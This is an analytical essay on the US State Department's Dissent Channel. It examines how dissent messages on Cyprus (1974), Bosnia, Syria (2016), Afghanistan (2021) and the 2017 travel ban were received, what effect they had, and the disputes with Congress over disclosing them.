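Boyatt submitted a formal dissent memo that August criticizing the department's handling of the crisis, too late to prevent the coup or the first invasion. The Nation calls his dissent prescient, but that fits the spring warnings better than the memo. The difference affects how much blame the Dissent Channel deserves, since Boyatt did not use it while the coup was still preventable, perhaps because he was getting a hearing without it.

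#### The fight over the memo

The memo became famous because Congress wanted it. In 1975 a House committee under Otis Pike of New York was investigating whether the intelligence agencies had given adequate warning of recent crises. Cyprus was one of its cases, which made Boyatt an ideal witness. Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, forbade junior and middle-level officials to tell the committee what policy advice they had given their superiors. The committee then subpoenaed the memo, and Kissinger refused to hand it over.

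Kissinger invoked the McCarthy years and argued that officers would stop writing candidly if Congress could later make them defend their advice in public. Many people in the Foreign Service found this persuasive, for the reasons that had led to the channel's creation. Kissinger offered instead to testify himself and to let senior officials answer for the policy.

The committee also had a good argument. The memo was evidence of how the government had performed, and it criticized the performance of Kissinger, who was withholding it. A rule meant to protect dissenters from exposure can also shield the Secretary from criticism. Both considerations favored withholding the memo, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced Kissinger.

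The department and the committee reached a compromise in November 1975. The department provided the contents of Boyatt's memo mixed with passages from other internal documents, without showing who had written which parts. The committee voted to accept this as compliance with the subpoena. It could then read the criticisms, but could not attribute any particular one to Boyatt or question him about it. Everyone involved already knew he had written the memo, so protecting him from having to defend each sentence was more useful than anonymity. The later fight over the Kabul message involved the same principle.

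Boyatt left the Cyprus desk but continued to advance, becoming deputy chief of mission in Chile and then ambassador to Upper Volta and to Colombia. His prominence may have helped, because any later setback would have looked like a reprisal.

Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in February 1975, over the administration's objections. Members were responding to Turkey's use of American weapons in the invasion and to pressure from Greek American voters. The memo can't have been responsible, because the committee had not yet obtained its contents.

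The department partly acted on the spring warnings by sending an instruction, but the instruction failed at the embassy in Athens. The formal memo probably got no further than the third stage, being read. Kissinger fought hard over it and must have known broadly what was in it, but there is no good evidence that it changed a decision.

### Bosnia, 1992 to 1995

Bosnia's war began in April 1992, when Bosnian Serb forces, with support from Serbia, set out to seize territory and drive out non-Serbs. By August reporters had found prison camps. The United Nations had imposed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia in 1991, which hurt the Bosnian government most because the Serbs had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment.

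Several Foreign Service officers used the Dissent Channel in 1992 to protest American inaction in Bosnia. The law professor Neal Katyal is among those who credit the protest with helping to bring about the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in late 1995. If they are right, this would be the channel's greatest success.

The evidence for the 1992 message itself is thin. According to Berndt and Holzer, more than a third of all dissent messages in the 1990s were about Europe, but that share includes messages about NATO enlargement as well as the Balkan wars. The messages that the department declassified in 2018 were all at least 35 years old when Berndt and Holzer wrote, so none dates from 1992. This makes it difficult to say exactly what the dissenters proposed, let alone who considered it.

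More is known about the officials who protested openly. George Kenney, the acting head of the Yugoslav desk, resigned in August 1992 and denounced the Bush administration's policy as ineffective. In April 1993 twelve State Department officials wrote to the new Secretary, Warren Christopher, urging military action against the Bosnian Serbs. Their letter leaked almost immediately. Three more officials resigned that August: Marshall Harris of the Bosnia desk, Stephen Walker of the Croatia desk, and Jon Western, an analyst who had spent months sorting through evidence of atrocities.

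Both the dissenters and their superiors had enough information. The dissenters wanted the United States to use air power or to let the Bosnian government arm itself. President Bill Clinton came close to this in May 1993, when he sent Christopher to Europe with a proposal to lift the embargo and strike Serb forces from the air. Britain and France, whose peacekeepers on the ground would have been exposed to retaliation, objected, and Clinton dropped the idea. The April letter may have strengthened the case for trying, but Clinton had already called for tougher action during his 1992 campaign.

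#### Did dissent lead to Dayton?

The timing counts against the claim that the dissents changed policy. The basic policy stayed the same for more than two years after the dissents of 1992 and 1993. It then changed within a few weeks in the summer of 1995, and other events explain that change much better than the dissents do.

On 11 July Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, which the United Nations had declared a safe area, and over the following days they murdered about 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys. The massacre discredited the peacekeeping policy that Britain and France had been defending. It also made the peacekeepers more likely to withdraw, and Clinton had promised to send American troops to help them leave. He could therefore no longer count on keeping American soldiers out of Bosnia by doing nothing.

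Congress added to the pressure by voting to lift the arms embargo, 69 to 29 in the Senate on 26 July and 298 to 128 in the House on 1 August. Clinton vetoed the bill, but both majorities were large enough to override him if members held to their votes, so he needed an alternative soon.

The military balance also shifted. In early August the Croatian army retook most of the territory in Croatia that Serb rebels had held since 1991. Croatian and Bosnian government forces then advanced in western Bosnia, and the Serb-held share of the country fell from about 70 percent to roughly half. After a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market on 28 August, NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted about three weeks. The Serb leaders now had reason to settle, and the front line was already close to the territorial division American negotiators had in mind.

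The strongest argument that the dissenters had influence is their effect on Congress. After resigning, Harris went to work for Frank McCloskey, a congressman who was pressing for intervention, and the others gave journalists and legislators well-informed criticism that the administration could not easily dismiss. They helped keep the embargo vote an issue for two years, though even this contribution looks small compared with the effect of Srebrenica and the Croatian offensive. They also had this influence only after leaving the government and speaking publicly, which the Dissent Channel was meant to make unnecessary.

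The Dayton agreement also fell short of what the dissenters had wanted. It kept Bosnia as a single state but gave 49 percent of it to a Serb republic whose forces had taken much of that territory through expulsion and murder.

The 1992 message can't be placed with confidence beyond the first stage (sent). Christopher knew of the 1993 letter, which arrived while he and Clinton were still choosing a policy, so it may have reached the fifth stage (weighed in the decision). It went no further when the allies refused to go along.

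## Syria, 2016: a message the Secretary heard and the President did not adopt

In June 2016, 51 State Department officials sent a dissent message asking for limited air strikes on the Syrian government. Secretary of State John Kerry read it within days, praised it in public and met some of the signers, a far warmer reception than Rogers gave the cable from Dhaka. President Barack Obama did not change his policy.

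The Syrian civil war began in 2011, and Obama soon called for President Bashar al-Assad to step down. In 2012 he threatened to act if Assad used chemical weapons. But he launched no strikes when a chemical attack killed more than 1,000 Syrians in August 2013, as PBS recalled in its coverage of the dissent. His later airstrikes in Syria targeted only the Islamic State (ISIS or ISIL), the extremist group that had seized large parts of Syria and Iraq. Russia entered the war on Assad's side in the fall of 2015. In February 2016 the United States and Russia arranged a partial ceasefire, the "cessation of hostilities", which Assad's forces repeatedly broke.

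### From air strikes to peace talks

*51 U.S. Diplomats Urge Strikes against Assad in Syria* (Landler, 2016) reports that almost all the signers were mid-level officials who had worked on Syria in the previous five years, and that many were career diplomats. They included a Syria desk officer and a former deputy to the American ambassador in Damascus. *Internal US Memo Critical of Syria Policy Draws 50-plus Signatures* (Dockins and Fatzick, 2016) reports that Robert Ford, a former ambassador to Syria, considered so many signatures highly unusual, if not unprecedented. Ford had resigned in 2014 out of frustration with the same policy.

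The signers wanted "a judicious use of stand-off and air weapons". Stand-off weapons, such as cruise missiles, let an attacker fire from beyond the reach of the other side's defenses. In the draft, a State Department (2016) document that reached the press, the signers reasoned from strikes to a settlement roughly as follows:

1. Assad has the military advantage and pays no price for breaking the ceasefire, so he has no reason to compromise.
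2. The United States answers egregious violations with targeted strikes, which makes further violations costly.
3. Assad's air force and artillery stop attacking opposition areas, the ceasefire holds and aid convoys get through.
4. Assad and his backers conclude that he can't win the war by force.
5. The United States leads talks modeled on the Iran nuclear negotiations, with Iran and Saudi Arabia taking part, and these produce a transitional government with full executive powers.

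The signers expected two other benefits. They thought the United States could not defeat ISIS without Syria's Sunni Arabs, who regarded Assad as their main enemy and would not become reliable partners while he bombed them. They also expected fewer people to flee a war that had already displaced 12 million of Syria's 23 million people and killed more than 400,000.

The argument is weakest where the signers expected a few strikes to persuade Assad that he could not win. Strikes small enough to avoid a wider war might not sway a ruler who thought that sharing power would destroy him, and strikes large enough to threaten his survival would be much harder to limit. The signers conceded that Assad "might prove resilient", but did not explain why they expected him to give way.

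Ford (2016), in *U.S. Diplomats Are Right on Syria*, cited Bosnia as a precedent, where the American envoy Richard Holbrooke negotiated with NATO air power behind him. The comparison supports the signers' case less than it might seem to. When NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, they were already losing ground to two armies, and no great power was fighting on their side. Assad was gaining ground in 2016 with help from the Russian air force.

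President Donald Trump ordered missile strikes on Syrian government targets in April 2017 and April 2018, both times after chemical attacks. Assad went on bombing opposition areas and made no serious move toward sharing power, which counts against the signers' theory. But the strikes didn't start a war with Russia, the danger that critics raised most often in 2016. They were only a partial test of what the signers had proposed, though, because they punished particular chemical attacks and had no large diplomatic effort behind them.

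Accounts differed on whether the signers wanted to remove Assad. CNN (2016) said they urged regime change as the only way to defeat ISIS, while the Cato Institute noted that they did not explicitly call for it. The Cato Institute's description is closer to the text. Still, a transitional government with full executive powers would have taken those powers from Assad, so he had good reason to see the proposal as a demand for his removal.

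### The objections and the signers' answers

The New York Times editorial board asked what would happen if limited strikes failed, and whether they would draw the United States into a confrontation with Russia (quoted at length in Defense One's *Go after Assad?*, 2016). The signers had already written that they were not advocating "a slippery slope that ends in a military confrontation with Russia", only a credible threat of targeted responses, and had acknowledged a significant risk to relations with Moscow. But, as the Cato Institute pointed out, they did not explain how to avoid a clash. They needed at least to outline what the United States would do if a strike killed Russian personnel, or if Russia shot down an American aircraft.

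In Just Security's *Would airstrikes against Assad be lawful and effective?*, the lawyers Ashley Deeks and Marty Lederman doubted that the President could begin such a campaign without Congress. Even if he could, they wrote, the War Powers Resolution would probably limit it to 60 days. Congress had not approved the strikes Obama asked it to authorize in 2013. The United Nations Charter also forbids the use of force against another state, and the Security Council had not authorized any against Assad. Deeks and Lederman added that the United States had never accepted humanitarian intervention as a legal exception.

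The signers did not discuss the law directly, although they never suggested that Obama should act without Congress. They came closest when they quoted a 17 May declaration by the International Syria Support Group, the countries sponsoring the peace talks, which allowed the group's ministers to exclude a persistent violator from the ceasefire and its protection. That is a weak basis for American strikes, because losing that protection doesn't give another country legal authority to attack, and the procedure depended on the group's co-chairs, one of which was Russia. Legal opinion was not unanimous, however. Just Security published "another legal view" the same day by Harold Koh, a former Legal Adviser of the State Department.

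American commanders had for some time been asking what would happen if Assad fell, and Landler noted that the draft did not address this. The signers implied that Assad would leave through negotiation, with a new government ready to replace him. That would be reassuring if the talks succeeded, but strikes might bring down the government before the parties had agreed on anything. Chas Freeman, a retired ambassador quoted in Naked Capitalism (2016), went further and accused the signers of embracing force without any diplomatic strategy. That seems unfair to us, since the signers described the talks they wanted in more detail than the strikes.

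Several critics also found it odd that diplomats wanted military action that the military did not. Phyllis Bennis, an opponent of the proposal, told Common Dreams (2016) that military leaders largely recognized that escalation would not work. Vice President Joe Biden complained in an interview that CNN reported that he had not seen a single recommendation explaining "how to do what they're talking about". The message did not include targets, an estimate of the forces required or a plan for the days after the first strike.

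Mid-level diplomats could hardly have written such a plan, and a message about foreign policy need not include one. The signers knew the negotiations and Syrian politics, and their central claim was that diplomacy could not succeed without pressure. The Pentagon's planners were not necessarily better judges of that. But a President deciding whether to bomb another country also needs military judgment, which the signers did not offer.

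### A week in June

Senior officials had only just received the message when the press reported it on 16 June. According to the New York Times' *State Department Draft Dissent Memo on Syria* (2016), a State Department official had given the paper a draft on the condition that it not publish the signers' names. CNN, which also saw a draft, credited the Wall Street Journal with the first report and said the department had since classified the document.

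On 17 June Kerry called the message important but said he had not read it. His spokesman, John Kirby, said officials were interested in other views but "none of those other options are better than the one we're pursuing" (The Washington Times (2016)). By 20 June Kerry had read the message, and The Washington Times quoted him as saying that it "was very good" and that he would meet the signers. According to The New Arab's *Kerry praises US cable calling for strikes in Syria*, he was speaking at a public event for college students. Kirby then explained that Kerry was praising a well-written argument, not endorsing it. The department also said the signers would face no reprisals.

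Kerry met about ten of the 51 dissenters on 21 June. The meeting lasted roughly half an hour, according to DW's *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented with Obama on Syria* (2016). He thanked them and said he took their views seriously. Kirby would not describe the discussion, citing the channel's confidentiality (Lee, *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented on Syria policy*, 2016). Such meetings were rare, though Landler mentions that Warren Christopher met officers who had written a 30-page dissent on the Balkans in the 1990s.

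The White House was polite about the use of the Dissent Channel but defended its Syria policy. At the 20 June briefing, a reporter asked whether Obama had read the message and shared Kerry's opinion of it (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest*, 2016). Earnest said he didn't know whether the President had read it and knew of no plans for him to meet the signers. He argued mainly that nobody could impose a military solution on Syria and that any aircraft or intelligence directed at Assad would be unavailable against ISIS.

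Two days later Obama had his weekly meeting with Kerry. Earnest told the White House press corps that the dissent was not the reason for the meeting, but he didn't rule out that it would come up. Earnest had not read the message, but judged from press reports that the administration had "previously considered" its ideas. When a reporter objected that the signers wanted leverage, not a military solution, Earnest asked how the United States could strike without harming civilians, what legal authority the President would have, and where the escalation would stop if a month of talks followed the first missiles and produced nothing.

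Officials told reporters they did not expect the message to change Obama's policy (Reuters' *Kerry meets authors of dissenting cable on U.S. Syria policy* (2016)), and it did not. Obama left office in January 2017 without ordering strikes to enforce the ceasefire.

Kerry certainly read the message. He probably answered it, although nobody outside the meeting can say whether he discussed the argument or merely thanked the signers. It is unknown whether anyone weighed the message in a decision. Dissent Channel messages go no higher than the Secretary, so Kerry would have had to take the case to Obama himself, and Kirby said that any advice Kerry gave the President had to remain private.

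### Did the message contain anything new?

Kerry had been arguing that force might help diplomacy before 51 officials made the same case in their dissent. Landler reports that he had pushed for stronger action partly to impose a diplomatic solution on Assad. In a debate in June 2013, he held up a State Department report warning that Assad would take inaction as a "green light" for further chemical attacks. In May 2016, a month before the dissent, he said publicly that Assad would be wrong to think Washington and its allies had ruled out force as a way to end the bombing or get aid through.

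A later commentary in Common Dreams concluded that the message had "all the earmarks" of an initiative with Kerry's blessing. This is possible, but the only evidence is that the signers agreed with him. Kerry saw Obama almost every week and could make the argument in person. He might have welcomed his staff's support, but he could benefit from the message without arranging it.

Obama had also heard the case many times. SOFREP noted in its annotation of the draft that officials had debated many of the draft's points inside the administration for years. In long interviews with the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, Obama had explained that he thought few threats in the Middle East justified direct American intervention, and that Assad was not one of them. He had also worried that if strikes failed, Assad would emerge stronger by surviving them and claiming to have defied the United States.

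A leader who ignores good advice may lack information, perhaps because a filter removed it, and would decide differently if he had it. Or he may know the main facts and arguments and still disagree, because he judges the risks differently or cares more about something else. The 1974 report on the Cai Lay school, which lost its key finding at the embassy in Saigon, is an example of missing information. Syria in 2016 was overwhelmingly a case of disagreement.

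Any government that doesn't want to reconsider a proposal can say it was "previously considered," and circumstances had changed since 2013. Russia had joined the war, which made strikes more dangerous, and the ceasefire was failing, which made the existing policy look worse. Obama may also not have known that dozens of experienced officials who had worked on the policy agreed with Kerry that the talks needed military support. But Earnest openly admitted that the policy had not yet achieved the results the administration wanted, so we doubt that the signatures would have surprised the President much.

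A bypass channel is well suited to missing information, because it skips clearance, where a superior could otherwise suppress what the subordinate knows.

The Dissent Channel can do much less when a leader has heard the advice and disagrees with it. It shouldn't be able to force the outcome, since voters elected Obama and not the signers. Dissenters can use it to tell the leader how many knowledgeable people think he is wrong, oblige someone to give reasons, and leave a record for a successor. But they usually need new evidence or a better option to change his mind, and skipping clearance makes that harder. The signers did not have to show their draft to the Legal Adviser's office or the Pentagon, and Deeks and Lederman doubted that the department's lawyers had contributed to it. Those offices would have raised the objections that Obama already held. A draft that answered them, with a legal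 basis and a plan for what to do if a strike failed, would have had a better chance of persuading him, though probably still a poor one.

### What the leak gained and cost

The leak took the argument beyond the Secretary and made the White House defend its policy in public for several days. Earnest's three questions were a more substantive reply than many dissenters receive. The leak probably also hurried Kerry, who went from not having read the message to arranging a meeting within three days. Members of Congress noticed too, including Edward Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who cited the dissent as proof that even Obama's own State Department thought the policy was failing.

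Royce's statement also shows a drawback of publicity. Once the President's opponents were using the message against him, any move toward the signers' position would have looked like a retreat under pressure in an election year. Officials had to respond before they had studied the argument, and some responded to a version that news coverage had simplified. Biden spoke of taking out Assad, and Earnest at first rejected a military solution that the signers had not proposed.

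We don't think the leak prevented a change of policy, because Obama was very unlikely to make one. It probably did more lasting damage to trust in the channel. Kirby had described the procedure as a way to express views "candidly and privately", and Landler notes that Christopher and his successors were frustrated when dissents became public. A Secretary who expects dissents to leak has less reason to encourage them or to discuss them frankly with the people who wrote them. The leaked draft could also have exposed all 51 signers, but the official who supplied it insisted on withholding their names.

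## Afghanistan, 2021: a warning a month before Kabul fell

On 13 July 2021, 23 Americans at the US embassy in Kabul sent a dissent message warning that the Afghan government could collapse. They asked Washington to start evacuating Afghans who had worked for the United States. Secretary Blinken read the message, and the first evacuation flight landed in Virginia two weeks later. But the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, when most of those Afghans were still waiting to leave.

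In February 2020, the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all American forces by May 2021. President Joe Biden decided in April 2021 to go ahead with the withdrawal on a later schedule, and on 8 July he set 31 August as the end of the military mission. He intended to keep the embassy open, so its staff had to judge how long the Afghan government could survive without American troops and what would happen to its supporters if it fell.

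### What the signers predicted and requested

The Wall Street Journal revealed the message on 19 August, four days after Kabul fell. According to Reuters' *US diplomats sent cable in mid-July warning of potential swift Taliban takeover* (2021), the Journal said the signers had warned that Kabul might fall as the troops withdrew. Blaze Media's *An internal State Department memo in July reportedly warned of Kabul collapse* (2021) says they warned of a possible collapse shortly after 31 August.

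The signers' main requests concerned the Special Immigrant Visa, which the United States offers to Afghans who worked for its forces or its embassy. About 20,000 people had applied, not counting their families. The signers wanted the government to start collecting applicants' information and begin evacuation flights by 1 August, according to The Gazette's *US diplomats sent memo urging swift evacuation of Afghan allies*. A source told NBC Bay Area (2021), which had not seen the text, that the signers also wanted Washington to describe Taliban atrocities firmly and directly.

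The dissent message had 23 signers. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote in a letter to Blinken that a State Department lawyer had confirmed the number at a committee briefing (McCaul, 2023). The department's briefers also said that most dissent messages have only one or two signers. Early reports put the number at about two dozen, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Tony Blinken Tells Congress ‘No One Anticipated’ Taliban Takeover of Afghanistan* gives 26.

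If the press accounts are right, even the signers were too optimistic about the timing. They expected Kabul to hold past the deadline, but it fell 16 days before. Blinken relied on this when he told Congress in September 2021 that the signers had worried about what would happen after the Americans left, and had not predicted a collapse before then. In later testimony that the Free Beacon quotes, he said the government's "most pessimistic assessments" had not foreseen so rapid a collapse. The dissent message is compatible with that statement, though the Free Beacon treats it as proof that he was wrong.

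Blinken's point does less to defend the preparations, because a government that expected Kabul to fall in September would still have needed to get people out in July and August. McCaul (2023) read the text that year and wrote that the signers had predicted events to a "remarkable extent" and that the department's response was "grossly inadequate". He was not a neutral reader, since he had been attacking the withdrawal for almost two years by then.

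### Thirty-three days

Others shared the signers' worry. In June the press reported an intelligence assessment that the Afghan government could fall within six months of the withdrawal. By mid-July some estimates put more than half the country's districts under Taliban control, according to the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, the American official who audited spending there. The senior generals later testified that they had wanted to keep 2,500 troops in the country, partly because they feared the Afghan army would collapse without them.

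The last column of the timeline counts working days after the message, the unit in which the department measures its replies.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Biden says relocation flights for visa applicants will begin that month, and calls a complete Taliban takeover highly unlikely | – |
| 13 July | The signers send their message, and senior officials in Washington receive it | 0 |
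| 14 July | The White House announces Operation Allies Refuge, the plan for the flights | 1 |
| 21 July | General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, says the Taliban hold about half of the district centers | 6 |
| 30 July | The first flight lands in Virginia with about 200 Afghans | 13 |
| 6 August | The Taliban capture their first provincial capital | 18 |
| 11 August | A defense official, citing US intelligence, tells reporters that Kabul could fall within 90 days | 21 |
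| 12 August | The Pentagon announces that it will send 3,000 troops to help reduce the embassy's staff | 22 |
| 15 August | The Taliban enter Kabul | 23 |
| 24 August | The normal window for a reply to the message opens | 30 |
| 30 August | The last American troops leave | 34 |

The department's normal deadline for a reply would have been 6 October, the sixtieth working day and more than five weeks after the last troops left. It could have met that deadline and still replied after the embassy had closed. The request for flights by 1 August left only 13 working days.

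An email quoted in *Biden's Failure in Afghanistan* (Monaghan, 2025) shows that the message quickly reached senior officials, with both Deputy Secretaries and the Under Secretary for Political Affairs receiving it on 13 July. The email's sender asked whether they wanted to give guidance "to shape our response". Monaghan, who writes for a conservative legal group that obtained the email, takes this as evidence that the department was mainly concerned with public relations. We think it was a routine request for help drafting the reply.

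According to the Journal, Blinken read the message soon after it arrived. He told Congress in mid-September that he had responded to it, so the reply took at most 44 working days. Neither his testimony nor McCaul's letters about the reply give an exact date. The best evidence that it came sooner is from Salman Ahmed, who directed the Policy Planning Staff in 2021. He told congressional staff in October 2023 that his office tried to answer faster when a subject was urgent, and that it had been in contact with some of the signers (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Interview of Salman Ahmed*, 2024). He also spent the second half of August in Qatar, helping with talks with the Taliban. We suspect that the reply went out before Kabul fell, but this is an inference.

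That summer, the channel lacked one of its safeguards, the Open Forum chair's check on replies. Ahmed said the chair's post had been vacant for years before he arrived and that the department filled it only in 2023.

### What was already planned and what the message may have changed

The announcement of flights came one day after the message, but Biden had already promised them on 8 July, when he said a State Department task force was working on them. In June, his administration had disclosed the general plan to relocate visa applicants. The first aircraft arrived two days before the signers' deadline, and almost certainly would have done so without their message.

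The low number of passengers was a bigger problem than the starting date. Only about 2,000 Afghans had reached the United States through the operation by the time Kabul fell. The first flights took people who had nearly finished their security checks, and most applicants were at earlier stages. The most useful part of the message was probably its request to begin collecting applicants' information, because unfinished paperwork kept people off the planes. There is no good evidence that the message sped up this work.

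The administration had a serious argument against a larger airlift. Biden said on 16 August that Afghan leaders had discouraged him from organizing a mass departure of educated people and American allies because they feared it would convince everyone else that the government was finished. If soldiers then stopped fighting, an evacuation meant as a precaution might have brought on the collapse. We find this argument more persuasive against a highly visible airlift in July than against the quieter preparations. Embassy staff could have collected passport details and arranged temporary housing in other countries without announcing that Kabul was about to fall.

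The government did speak more firmly about Taliban violence in the following weeks. On 28 July Blinken warned that an Afghanistan that committed atrocities against its own people would become a pariah state. On 2 August the embassy publicly accused the Taliban of massacring civilians in the border district of Spin Boldak. The dissent message may have encouraged these statements, but reports of the killings are enough to explain them.

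The message had its clearest effect inside the Policy Planning Staff. Ahmed told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his office had done little on Afghanistan before the message and had no officer dedicated to the country. The message contained some recommendations his office could act on, and the office soon began to study the consequences of a Taliban takeover, including whether to recognize a Taliban government and how to pursue terrorists under one. Ahmed also asked for briefings on the negotiations, and in early August he joined the American envoy, Zalmay Khalilzad, at a meeting with the United Nations.

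Ahmed had managed the channel, so he had some reason to present it favorably. But we are inclined to believe him, because he also said that Taliban advances would have drawn more officials into the subject anyway, and he conceded that it would have been useful to involve his office earlier. However, the new work dealt with the diplomatic aftermath of a takeover and could do little for people trying to get out beforehand.

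His account also points to a weakness in the channel. Neither Ahmed nor anyone on his staff attended the National Security Council meetings that coordinated the withdrawal. The meetings included the departments that would have to carry out an evacuation, among them the Pentagon, which had the aircraft and troops. According to The American Prospect, the message never reached the White House, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, learned of it from the press. Department officials told McCaul's committee in 2023 that sharing the message with the White House would have been inappropriate.

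Blinken could have carried the argument into those meetings, but it isn't known whether he did. Berndt and Holzer quote him telling the Senate that he "factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions". If we take him at his word, the message reached the fifth stage, because he considered it while he could still act. Ahmed's contingency work takes it partway into the sixth. The evidence doesn't support a larger claim, because the administration had already planned the main step that matched the signers' requests.

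The Afghanistan case involved both missing information and disagreement. Senior officials knew that the Taliban were advancing, and they had received other pessimistic forecasts. The signers could add a judgment from Kabul about how little time remained. Leaders can easily discount such a judgment, because they can accept that a collapse is possible and still plan for it to happen later, when it would be more convenient.

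### Two reviews with different authors

The State Department and the House Foreign Affairs Committee each investigated what had gone wrong. Daniel Smith, a senior career diplomat, led the department's after-action review. His team interviewed more than 150 current and former officials and finished in March 2022, and the department published part of the review on 30 June 2023. The team was examining its own institution at the request of the Secretary whose decisions were in question.

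Smith's team found that senior officials under both Trump and Biden had given too little thought to worst-case scenarios and how soon they might follow the withdrawal. It was unclear in 2021 which senior official was in charge of the department's part in planning an evacuation. The team also found that officials had held back some crisis planning for fear of signaling a loss of confidence in the Afghan government. This supports the administration's account of its motives, but also shows that the concern affected preparation as well as public action.

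McCaul's Republican staff wrote the committee's report, *Willful Blindness*, and published it in September 2024, about eight weeks before a presidential election. They argued that the Biden administration had been determined to leave whatever the consequences and had put appearances ahead of security. They treated the dissent message as one of the warnings the administration failed to heed. The committee's Democrats rejected the report as partisan and put more weight on Trump's agreement with the Taliban and on the lack of planning they said he had left behind.

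Democratic staff had pursued this second point when they questioned Ahmed. They read him Smith's earlier testimony about the Trump administration's plans. Smith said his team had found plans for evacuating the embassy but no comprehensive plan for "what might follow" a military withdrawal. Ahmed said he hadn't seen one either when he took office in January 2021. The next administration therefore started late, but that doesn't excuse its failure to complete a plan by July.

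The department's reviewers and the committee's Republicans had different interests, so their agreement that the government prepared too little for a rapid collapse is more convincing than either document alone. Milley's 2024 testimony also supports this conclusion. He said the State Department decided on a full military evacuation too late, on 14 August, which was a month after the dissent message and the day before Kabul fell.

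Smith's review led to a more lasting change than the message had. On its recommendation, the Policy Planning Staff began convening senior officials to identify unlikely but very damaging events that could happen in the next 6 to 18 months, and to ask whether anyone had a plan for them. Ahmed chaired these meetings and strongly advised his successors to continue them. Such meetings might have helped the signers in July 2021, because someone with authority would have had a standing duty to consider the outcome they feared.

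### The fight over the text

McCaul first asked for the message in August 2021, days after its existence became public. So did Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who then chaired the committee, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Questions Blinken on Continued Failure to Produce Dissent Cable, Threatens Subpoena* (2023) acknowledges. Neither had obtained it by January 2023, when McCaul became chairman after Republicans won the House. He sent three more letters that winter and, on 28 March, subpoenaed the message and the department's reply.

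The department offered a summary of each document and a briefing instead. Holly Holzer, then overseeing the channel, led the briefing on 27 April. The message was four pages long, and its summary was about one. The department said it had left out details that might identify the signers or were not relevant to the committee's needs, but McCaul complained that Holzer could not explain how this accounted for nearly three missing pages.

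On 5 May he threatened to hold Blinken in contempt of Congress if the department did not comply by 11 May. He also offered to accept any one of three arrangements:

- a copy without names or other identifying marks
- a private reading of the full text, with a promise not to publish a signer's name without permission
- a private reading of the text with only the names removed

The department missed the deadline, and McCaul began moving toward a contempt vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *McCaul moves toward holding Blinken in contempt for again defying subpoena* (2023). He paused when the department agreed to let him see the documents, though Courthouse News' *Backing off contempt threat, McCaul agrees to view Afghanistan dissent channel* notes that the subpoena stayed in force. He and Meeks read the message and the reply at the State Department on 23 May, in an arrangement close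 to the third option. Six days later McCaul asked for the same access for all 51 members of the committee. The department agreed, as Vote Smart's *McCaul secures access to dissent cable for all HFAC members* reports. McCaul called it the first time the department had let Congress view a dissent message.

The terms were still strict. When Ahmed's interview turned to the contents of the message that October, a department representative stopped the discussion until it could continue in a classified session. The contempt resolution that the committee advanced against Blinken in September 2024 concerned a separate matter, his refusal to appear at a hearing.

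McCaul had a strong case for seeing the original, because the department his committee was investigating wanted to choose which parts of the evidence the committee could read. After his visit, he wrote that the original conveyed the urgency of the warnings in a way the one-page summary "could not and did not". He had an interest in finding the summary inadequate, but his complaint is plausible, since a summary can report every recommendation accurately and still fail to convey the signers' sense of how little time they had.

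The department had proposed to follow the 1975 compromise over Thomas Boyatt's Cyprus memo, but Boyatt said the resulting blended document misrepresented what he wrote.

The department mainly argued, as Kissinger had in 1975, that sharing messages would have a "profound chilling effect" on future writers. Berndt and Holzer add that leaks can turn the channel into a political weapon against dissenters or senior officials. Removing the names helps only partly, because colleagues may still recognize the author. Officers may also want to tell the Secretary things they would never want the President's opponents to quote.

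Three retired ambassadors who had served in difficult places disagreed. Ryan Crocker, a former ambassador to Afghanistan, thought the subject was so important that Congress should receive the text with the names removed. James Jeffrey, writing in Just Security, supported releasing a redacted version as an exception, and expected this to encourage dissent rather than inhibit it. Boyatt argued that exposure forces officials to confront their mistakes. They were right that a department can more comfortably ignore a message that nobody outside will read. But retired ambassadors no longer depend on the department for their next assignment, so they may underestimate a junior officer's fears.

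McCaul also replied that if officials stopped writing, it would be because the administration had failed to heed the 2021 warning. Ignoring dissent surely does discourage it, but disclosing it can discourage officers too. The chilling effect is also very hard to measure, because there is no record of messages that officers were afraid to write.

On balance we think the final arrangement was reasonable, because the main warning had been in the newspapers since August 2021, Kabul had already fallen, and committee members could learn what the signers had written without learning who they were. The case for access would have been much weaker in July 2021, when Blinken was still deciding what to do. A writer who expected Congress to read her message within weeks might have written it for Congress, and the Secretary might have done the same with his reply.

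## The travel ban, Gaza and USAID: mass dissent and the channel since 2017

In January 2017 about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent message against President Trump's travel ban, roughly twenty times as many as had signed the Syria message seven months earlier. In March 2025 more than 700 people signed another against the dismantling of USAID. Between the two, Secretary Blinken received several smaller messages about the war in Gaza.

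### The travel ban

On 27 January 2017, a week after taking office, Trump barred most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days. He also stopped admitting refugees for 120 days, and Syrian refugees indefinitely. The administration said it needed the time to check how well the government screened applicants.

A draft dissent passed from embassy to embassy over the following days, and employees added their names. The drafters argued that the ban would not prevent terrorism, because American citizens had committed most of the attacks in the country since September 2001. They expected the ban to hurt the economy and anger governments whose help the United States needed. They thought the department could make the visa process more secure without shutting out more than 200 million people.

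The legal website Lawfare published a draft of the message on 30 January, before the organizers had submitted it. When a reporter asked about it that day, Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said that the "career bureaucrats" who objected "should either get with the program or they can go".

The signers had only used a procedure that their department's rules protect. Trump had promised such restrictions during his campaign, and an official who won't carry out a lawful policy should probably resign, but the signers had not refused to do anything. The acting Attorney General, Sally Yates, had told government lawyers not to defend the order, and Trump dismissed her that same evening. The rules protecting dissent apply to supervisors and colleagues, so Spicer broke none of them, but an officer still deciding whether to sign could reasonably have taken his remark as a threat.

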